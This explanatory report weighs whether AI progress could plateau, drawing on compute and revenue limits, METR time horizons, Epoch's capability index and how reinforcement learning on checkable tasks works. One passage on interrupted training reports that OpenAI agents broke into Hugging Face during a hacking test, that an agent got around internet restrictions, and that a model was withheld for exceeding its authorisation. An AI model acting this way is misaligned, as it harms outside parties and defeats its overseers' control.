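# Plateau scenarios for AI progress: how to judge the limits set by checkable tasks, revenue and chip supply

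## What a plateau in AI progress would be

A plateau in AI progress would be a lasting period in which the most capable AI systems improve far more slowly than before, or hardly at all. The question that matters most is whether such a period could begin before general AI exists, meaning AI that can do nearly all non-physical work at least as well as skilled people. (Forecasters draw that line in different places, so any date for general AI needs reading together with its author's definition.)

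The argument for a plateau is largely economic. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the cost of the computing power behind the most advanced models grew 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Nobody can pay for such growth indefinitely unless the models earn the money back.

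### Three inputs and the money behind them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces progress to three inputs: compute, algorithmic progress and data. Over 30 countries and international bodies helped guide the report, which reviews the evidence on AI. Compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in chips. For the largest training runs, it has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, and estimates of its pace range widely, from two to six times a year. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns, and training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

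These inputs depend on one another. A larger training run needs more data, and researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take compute. Bengio and colleagues note that research and development accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute. A shortage of chips could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, though Hobbs and colleagues consider the size of that effect uncertain.

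Compute is also the input that money buys most directly, and the money has come from a cycle in which a developer trains a better model, sells access to it, and attracts investors with the revenue and the prospect of more. The developer then buys or rents more chips, uses some to serve customers, and trains a better model on the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from a research group that tracks the industry, dates the boom to 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue followed, and the chip designer Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. By the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate, the industry had sold AI chips equal in peak speed to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s, the usual unit for such counts. The few developers that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic,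 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) probably had access to less than half of the chips then running.

The cycle depends partly on expected revenue, because investors pay for chips before the models that will use them exist. It could therefore stop while revenue was still rising, if revenue rose less than investors expected. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a potential ceiling on capabilities. In their account, companies may cut their investments sharply if those investments fail to generate revenue. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow, and further gains would have to come more from algorithms.

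### A chain of claims

The version of the argument that leads to a plateau starts from a recent change in training. Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, whose results a computer or a person can easily and reliably judge right or wrong. Examples include code that comes with tests and sums with known answers. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. This method has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Hobbs and colleagues report signs that these gains carry over to other work less well than gains from the older method of training a model to predict the next word in enormous bodies of text.

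From there the plateau scenario runs through five claims, each of which can fail.

1. Automation stays within checkable tasks. Models go on improving at code and mathematics but not at work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. This fails if practice on checkable tasks produces general ability, or if developers find reliable ways to score the rest.
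2. Revenue growth therefore stalls, because customers have bought most of the narrow automation they can use. This fails if checkable work is valuable enough on its own to keep revenue climbing for years.
3. Developers cannot fund further growth in chip purchases. This fails if other money, for instance the profits of a parent company's older businesses, fills the gap for long enough.
4. Chip output could not keep multiplying in any case. This fails if factories expand, or individual chips improve, faster than the sceptics allow.
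5. Capabilities flatten short of general AI. This fails if algorithmic progress makes up for the missing compute, if AI speeds up AI research enough to do the same, or if general AI arrives before the limits take hold.

The claims about checkable tasks, revenue and funding form one route to slower compute growth. The claim about chip output is a separate route that doesn't depend on the others, since AI could earn enormous sums and still run short of factories. Multiplying all five probabilities together therefore wouldn't give the chance of a plateau. As an illustration, if each route had an even chance of slowing compute growth by some date, and the two were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be three in four.

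These limits affect one another. A shortage of chips restricts the models companies can build and the customers they can serve, which reduces revenue. Low revenue in turn discourages chipmakers from starting factories that take three to five years to build. But when buyers stop bidding for chips, chip designers' profit margins shrink and each dollar buys more compute.

An early version of the argument, based on spending, shows how the two limits can lead to much the same result. In *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2025) calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year. Improvements in price-performance (how much compute a dollar buys) supplied about 1.4-fold, and rising spending supplied the rest. On that path, a single training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he thought borderline plausible,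 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending stopped rising, computing power would grow only about 1.4-fold a year.

A commenter on the essay redid the calculation from chip production. The compute for a training run is the performance of each square millimetre of chip, times the area of AI chips the world produces, times the share of them used in the run. The commenter put yearly growth in these factors at 1.35-fold, 1.65-fold and 1.5-fold, which multiply to about 3.3-fold, close to Nesov's figure. But the share used in one run cannot exceed 100%, and AI chip production could expand quickly within existing factories only while other products still filled most of them. Without those one-time gains, the commenter guessed that production would grow 1.3-fold a year and hardware performance 1.2-fold, or about 1.56-fold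 combined. Nesov reached nearly the same number after allowing for some continued growth in spending. At that rate compute doubles about every 19 months, compared with under seven months on the earlier trend.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two adjusted their assumptions in conversation with each other. Nesov also said that he did not particularly expect this future, but could not confidently rule it out. The exercise does establish that refuting one limit does not refute the other.

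### Slowdowns, crashes and pauses

Nesov uses the word "slowdown" in his title because compute that grows 1.56-fold a year is still growing. A slowdown in AI progress is a fall in the rate of improvement that leaves progress well above zero. Epoch AI concludes that the leading developers cannot keep quadrupling their compute every year for long without an economic transformation, but it finds no reason to expect a "wall" when growth slows. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips keeps rising for years, newer chips are better than older ones, and researchers can still train new models on a fixed amount of compute. Whether slower growth in compute leads to a plateau in capability depends on how closely capability tracks compute, and much of the disagreement is about that relationship.

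A stock-market fall differs from a plateau in AI progress. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and they can halve while data centres keep running and customers keep paying. A crash affects capabilities only if it cuts off funding for new chips, and only until that funding returns. Drawing a comparison with the telecoms projects of the dot-com boom, Nesov described a scenario in which a slowdown around 2030 bankrupts many AI companies and investment then grows again from a lower base. Hobbs and colleagues also allow for the reverse, a technical stall during a period of high investment.

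Developers or governments could also pause work for safety reasons despite having the means to continue. A long pause would look exactly like a plateau on a graph of capabilities, but an observer could not infer from it whether revenue or chip supply had reached a limit, and progress could resume as soon as somebody decided to restart the work.

### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

The most official treatment of these possibilities is a set of four scenarios from the OECD, whose analysts worked with Bengio and colleagues to fit them into the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

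| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human prompting and checking | Passenger aircraft speed, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for structured reasoning and computer work; poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1940s to 1960s |
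| Progress continues | Do many professional digital tasks that take a person a month, under high-level direction | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks; robots still mostly lag | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

In the first scenario, gains from existing approaches hit fundamental limits after 2025. Bengio and colleagues list several possible causes. Larger training runs and stronger reasoning systems might yield diminishing returns, developers might be unable to get enough compute or another essential input, investors might pull back sharply, or researchers might find no major new algorithms. Hobbs and colleagues add that public caution and government policy could slow progress, deliberately or not. Their "progress stalls" scenario is therefore broader than the plateau scenario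 above, because it includes pauses and purely technical failures as well as shortages of money and chips. The resulting systems still need detailed instructions and review, lose track of long tasks, and cannot robustly form memories or learn new skills.

One of the paper's variations, "AI as a Narrow Tool", comes closer to the plateau scenario. In it, reinforcement learning makes systems better at problems such as coding and theorem proving, but the skill does not carry over to other kinds of problem, and the systems cannot string tasks together to pursue a larger goal. This is almost exactly the claim about checkable tasks, but without the financial consequences. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes some of those consequences in its "Plateau" scenario, where AI settles into useful but narrow applications while investment in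 the United States stalls.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios and hold that the evidence cannot exclude any of them. They observe that some algorithmic innovation is likely by 2030 and that even disappointing returns from scaling would probably bring incremental gains, both of which count against a stall. Their evidence stops at October 2025, which matters most for the first scenario. They quantified that scenario by assuming that systems would level off at twice the task length they could then manage, which came to four hours for software engineering at a 50% success rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, for a model released in the same month as the OECD paper. In software, a halt at roughly the 2025 level is therefore no longer possible, though progress could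 still plateau later at a higher level.

### Two measures of capability

The four-hour and 12-hour figures are time horizons, a measure devised by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The length of a task is the time a human expert would take to complete it.

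METR's researchers described the construction in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled about 170 tasks in software and research, from jobs of a few seconds to jobs of many hours, and timed people with the relevant expertise on them. They then ran each model on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

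chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks lengthen. When t equals h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter, often by a lot: Bengio and colleagues put the best systems of 2025 at just over two hours for 50% and 25 minutes for 80%.

A 12-hour horizon describes performance on tasks like METR's. It does not mean that a model works for 12 hours, or that it can do half of everything that takes a person 12 hours. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how these tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. No task involves other autonomous agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. The automatic scoring matters most for the plateau question, because a model that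 is good only at checkable tasks could reach longer and longer horizons on such a suite while remaining as narrow as the sceptics say. METR has begun to respond. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

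The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, deals with a different problem. Any single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) stops being informative once the best models score near 100%, so no one test can follow progress for long. Epoch AI therefore stitches 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models that took several of them to work out which are harder. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

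expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of about 145. Raising capability from 140 to 150 on the index lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on the steep one. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores, without using models' release dates or compute. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

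The points have meaning only on that scale, so a score of 150 does not represent a fraction of human ability. The index can show a change of pace. Steady progress adds roughly the same number of points each year, and in a plateau that number would shrink towards zero. The index shares one weakness with the time horizon, because most benchmarks, as Lee points out, consist of well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks.

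Any test of the chain should start with both measures, because a plateau already under way ought to be visible in them. If they show none, the argument depends on prediction. The next questions are then whether training on checkable tasks produces general ability, how much paid work AI could take over if it did not, and whether the revenue from that work could buy the next round of chips. Chip supply needs to be examined separately, because limited factory output could hold compute back even if buyers wanted more chips. Together, the limits on money and chips give a range for how fast the leading developers' compute can grow. Judging how a plateau would affect the prospects for general AI also requires converting that range into a rate of capability growth.

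## Reading the capability trend for signs of flattening

Growth that will continue and growth that is about to level off can look alike for years. An exponential multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A logistic curve, the usual S-shaped alternative, begins in the same way and then bends towards a ceiling. For METR's time horizon h, it takes the form

h = γ / (1 + e^(−δ(t − t₀)))

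where t is the date, γ is the ceiling, δ sets the speed and t₀ is the turning point. There the curve stands at exactly half its ceiling and gains the most hours per month. Long before that date it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Its percentage growth rate at any moment is δ(1 − h/γ), so a curve at 10% of its ceiling has lost only a tenth of its original growth rate, and a curve at half its ceiling has lost half.

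Flattening would therefore show up as a doubling time that keeps getting longer. Measurement error makes this hard to see early. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the rate METR (2026) estimated for models since 2023, one doubling every 131 days.

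The Epoch Capabilities Index has to be read differently because a straight line on it already corresponds to exponential growth in horizons. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb of about five index points for each doubling of the 80% horizon.

### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) makes the most developed case that the trend has already begun to flatten. The paper, by three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, fits a logistic curve to METR's measurements of 15 models that had led the field, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point falls on 6 June 2025. METR's original study had also tried an S-curve, but put the turning point far in the future.

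The shape of the fitted curve depends heavily on whether the fit uses the horizon or its logarithm. METR fits the logarithm, so a 20% miss counts equally for a model with a one-minute horizon and a model with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself and minimised the squared error, so a 20% miss on a two-hour horizon adds 14,400 times as much to the total error as a 20% miss on a one-minute horizon. The few models of late 2024 and 2025 therefore determine the shape of their curve, and those models' horizons rose in a nearly straight line, as the middle of an S-curve does.

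The S-curve has a mean squared error of 27 on these data, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR did not fit its curve to minimise this error, and the S-curve has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. They present the S-curve as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have disproved exponential growth.

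A better test is to work out the ceiling and compare it with later models. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded METR's readings for two models on either side of the turning point: 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June. Since a logistic curve tops out at twice its value at the turning point, the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours. (This is an estimate from the neighbouring readings, but even a 15-minute error at the turning point would leave the ceiling below four hours.)

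Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, the same month as the last model in the fit, and its current reading is 4.9 hours. That reading uses METR's larger set of tasks, which raised it by 11%, so the equivalent on the old tasks is about 4.4 hours. This is above the ceiling, but the interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours is too wide to be sure that the model exceeded it.

Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the curve. The change of tasks raised GPT-5's reading by 55%. If the ceiling rose by as much, it would be 5.3 hours, which is the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 and less than half its central estimate. METR's reading for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model evaluated in early 2026, is at least 16 hours. The simple S-curve has failed, but this rules out only one particular ceiling. Refitting the curve to newer data could give a later turning point that would be just as hard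 to reject at first.

### Base models, reasoning and a later turning point

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of the trend, which is harder to test. They split capability into what a base model can do and what training in step-by-step reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Both components follow S-curves over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Because the components multiply, their product can keep looking exponential after one levels off if the other is rising fast. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that a product of evenly staggered S-curves keeps growing until the last one passes its turning point, and then flattens. On this view, the record since 2019 combines two waves, and only a third breakthrough of similar size would keep the growth going.

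The estimated turning point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so one could hardly have distinguished the two using measurements from before that summer.

The statistical support for the two-part model is thin. Its mean squared error is 204 with S-shaped components and 2,875 with exponential ones, but this gap must come largely from the fitting procedure. METR's plain exponential, which is the exponential version with the reasoning term switched off, has an error of 340. A procedure that minimised mean squared error would therefore have reached 340 or lower with the more flexible exponential version. The procedure used instead maximised the likelihood of the AI models' results on individual tasks, so the gap is weak evidence about whether growth is exponential.

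A later experiment also counts against the claim that base ability levelled off. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). They estimated its 50% horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. Their earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Reasoning training may also improve what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, so the result doesn't measure base ability alone. Still, if base ability had passed its turning point in 2024, it should not have beaten a forecast by that much in 2026.

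Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the nearest thing to an independent check on the curve-fitting. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series, scored them mainly on how well they predicted the next six months, and then repeated this with longer and longer stretches of data. On METR's horizons, the Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics tests, progress had sped up relative to a steady trend since 2023. The curve that predicted best gave reasoning models a separate trend, two to three times as steep as that of other models. The fourth series, from a coding test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

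Epoch AI did not test an S-curve in the same way, because none of the eight curves levels off. Its results show that, up to the spring of 2026, most of these measures had bent upwards from the steady trend, whereas a plateau would bend them downwards. Epoch AI cautions that the three faster series consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 therefore required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although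 both are tenfold gains. The best models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by the spring of 2025. If underlying progress had only held steady, the doubling time should then have lengthened, but it did not.

Ge and colleagues have since turned their paper into a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and given it a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the abstract, they still say they are not making a rigorous forecast, and they now also call for better ways to evaluate forecasts of AI progress.

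### Readings in late 2026

The Capabilities Index gives the clearest current picture. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. That is 16 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, a gain of about 15 points a year. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Naam's rule of thumb, 14 points a year means that horizons double every 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days. By November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index.

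Some of the hardest tests can no longer help show whether AI progress is flattening. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. That score left only one problem unsolved, so Tier 4 results must now level off even if models keep improving.

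The time horizon has no maximum score, but it becomes hard to estimate once a model passes nearly every task, because too few failures remain to show where its success rate would drop to one half. The estimate then depends on extrapolating beyond the longest tasks. METR treats readings above 16 hours as unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, so the suite cannot show whether progress has plateaued beyond that point. METR's update of 20 November 2026 extends the range with longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that the new plot shows some capabilities still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

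| Measure | Recent reading | Can it still reveal a plateau? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
| METR's 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6); at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | Not above 16 hours |
| 50% horizon without written reasoning | Roughly 15 to 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) | Barely, as the model passes most tasks |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | No |
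| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours | 46% success (October 2026) | Yes, if the mix of tasks stays similar |

The last row comes from tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to AI agents during their normal work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may hand over different work as the models improve, so the trend is less certain than the figures suggest.

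Naam draws a much less favourable conclusion about AI's abilities from similar data. He calculates that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, their 80% horizon, is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give figures more than 30 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. The gap between his figures and the extrapolated ones is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI does unaided in ordinary work. The evidence on growth covers only a few months at one company, and success rates on longer tasks rose substantially over a slightly longer period. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers only the level of capability. It reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work,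 and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The capability trend at Anthropic may even be getting steeper. After 11 weeks at the company, METR's staff concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident.

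Outsiders cannot check most of that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Naam argues that much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would raise its own rate of progress but not the industry's. The Capabilities Index, which covers every developer, supports the more modest conclusion that progress was continuing at about its recent pace.

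### Earlier calls of a plateau

The economic argument for a slowdown predates ChatGPT. *AI and Compute* (2022), from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, warned that growth in training compute would soon slow and might already be slowing, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion among the processors that trained them. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a landmark model of 2012, an average growth of 5.3-fold a year. CSET thought it almost certain that developers could not maintain that rate, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds roughly the same pace.

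CSET was forecasting the growth of compute, and it expected AI to keep advancing through better algorithms and hardware. It correctly identified costs and chip supply as constraints but got the timing wrong, because spending rose enough to delay them by years.

In November 2024, industry insiders saw AI models' performance levelling off despite huge investment, according to *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, an AFP report carried by Hürriyet Daily News. Scott Stevenson, who runs a company that makes AI for lawyers, argued that scaling on language data alone was bound to hit a wall. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall" on 14 November.

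Both may have been partly right. Ge and colleagues estimate that the turning point in base ability came one week after Altman's post, which partly vindicates Stevenson. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months earlier, and the speed-up that Epoch AI later measured began with models of that kind. Those who predicted a general stall saw that one method was weakening but overlooked its replacement.

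GPT-5 prompted another round of doubt in August 2025. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* describes a disappointing launch with marginal benchmark gains, and says Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in November. METR's figures showed no stall. Its 50% horizon for GPT-5 was 137 minutes, up from 92 minutes for o3 less than four months earlier. That implies a doubling every six and a half months, slightly faster than the seven-month trend METR had published that spring.

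A commenter on tdo's post made the narrower argument that METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5, only 25 minutes, was strong evidence against the AI 2027 forecast. One version of that forecast had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter was right about the date, since GPT-5.2's horizon was 66 minutes in December. But by Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours early in 2026.

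Users' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. GPT-6.2 Astra came near the top of the Capabilities Index in November 2026, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most users disliked it, partly because it often misjudged what they wanted.

This record should make anyone cautious about announcing a plateau, but three failed predictions don't show that the next one will fail. Forecasters have also had to revise their predictions because progress was faster than they expected. Ajeya Cotra of METR published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her predictions for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

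*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because reinforcement learning's share of spending can't keep multiplying as it approaches the whole budget. The Capabilities Index had shown no slowdown by the autumn of 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

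### Changed tests and interrupted training

Changing the test can create an apparent bend in the trend or hide a real one. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. Comparing GPT-5 on the old suite (2.3 hours) with Claude Opus 4.5 on the new one (4.9 hours) makes the horizon seem to have more than doubled. With both models on the new suite, the gain is about 40%. Comparing GPT-5 on the new suite with Opus 4.5 on the old one shrinks the gain to roughly 25%, which could be mistaken for the start of a plateau.

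Missing measurements can also mislead. METR says it may measure models late or skip releases because its capacity is limited, so a gap on its chart may reflect a shortage of staff time.

A gap in 2026 could also reflect a decision to pause training or withhold a model. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it halted further training after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new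 AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

On a chart of OpenAI's public flagship models, these events leave a gap from early September to 17 November, when the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's methods went on improving during the gap, while it withheld a model for safety reasons.

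Withholding models also makes the public record lag behind developers' internal progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public releases alone could suggest steady progress with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes unreleased models. The same lag could also hide a slowdown if a developer's newest internal models were disappointing while the public was still receiving older advances. Unlike a pause, a technical limit would appear as smaller and smaller gains across successive models from several developers, trained with more compute, on tests that still had room for higher scores.

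## Whether training on checkable tasks produces general ability

The plateau scenario holds only if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has narrow effects. Some sceptics argue that this training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, so its earlier training sets a ceiling on its ability. Others argue that the gains, however large, stay within mathematics and programming. Either claim could be true without the other.

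### Attempts, checks and updates

Developers start from a base model, which has so far learned only to predict text (a stage called pre-training). Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which researchers abbreviate to RLVR, for "verifiable rewards", then runs in a loop. The model makes several attempts at one problem and writes out its reasoning each time. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward r of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In GRPO, a common version of the method, each attempt then gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

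advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The last step adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing attempt gets −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. After many rounds, the model may solve this problem nearly every time instead of a quarter of the time.

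If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a problem adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has only a 7.7% chance of at least one pass in a group of eight. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance is 0.8%. The model therefore learns least from the problems it is furthest from solving. This is a serious handicap, but practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones until a few attempts begin to pass.

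The reward also goes to the attempt as a whole. A careful derivation earns the same reward as a shaky one that happens to reach the right number. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that nothing therefore encourages robust or reusable intermediate steps, and it adds a second reward for reasoning that carries over to other models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this method reached the same average accuracy in about 2.5 times fewer training steps.

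### Work that is hard to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls the "verifier's law". He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality.

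Wei supports the law with the record of AI benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to score and most of which AI has since solved. That record is weak evidence about other work, because researchers choose benchmarks partly for being easy to score, as Wei notes. It would include few failures on uncheckable tasks even if such failures were common.

Developers can make some tasks easier to check by paying experts to prepare answers and tests in advance. A competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a programming exercise becomes checkable once somebody has written enough tests for it. Wei gives a new diet as an example of a task that is hard to make checkable this way. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population takes years. A choice of research direction is also slow to evaluate, and experts may disagree about whether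 it was good even after the results are in.

Task length is a separate problem, because longer attempts give the model less information per unit of compute, even when the check is perfect. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates the effect in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pre-training, the model can learn from every token (a word or part of a word), gaining at most about 16 bits per token at the start and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether it passed, and that result carries at most one bit. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens.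 The model would then have roughly a millionth as much information to learn from, per unit of compute, as it had in pre-training.

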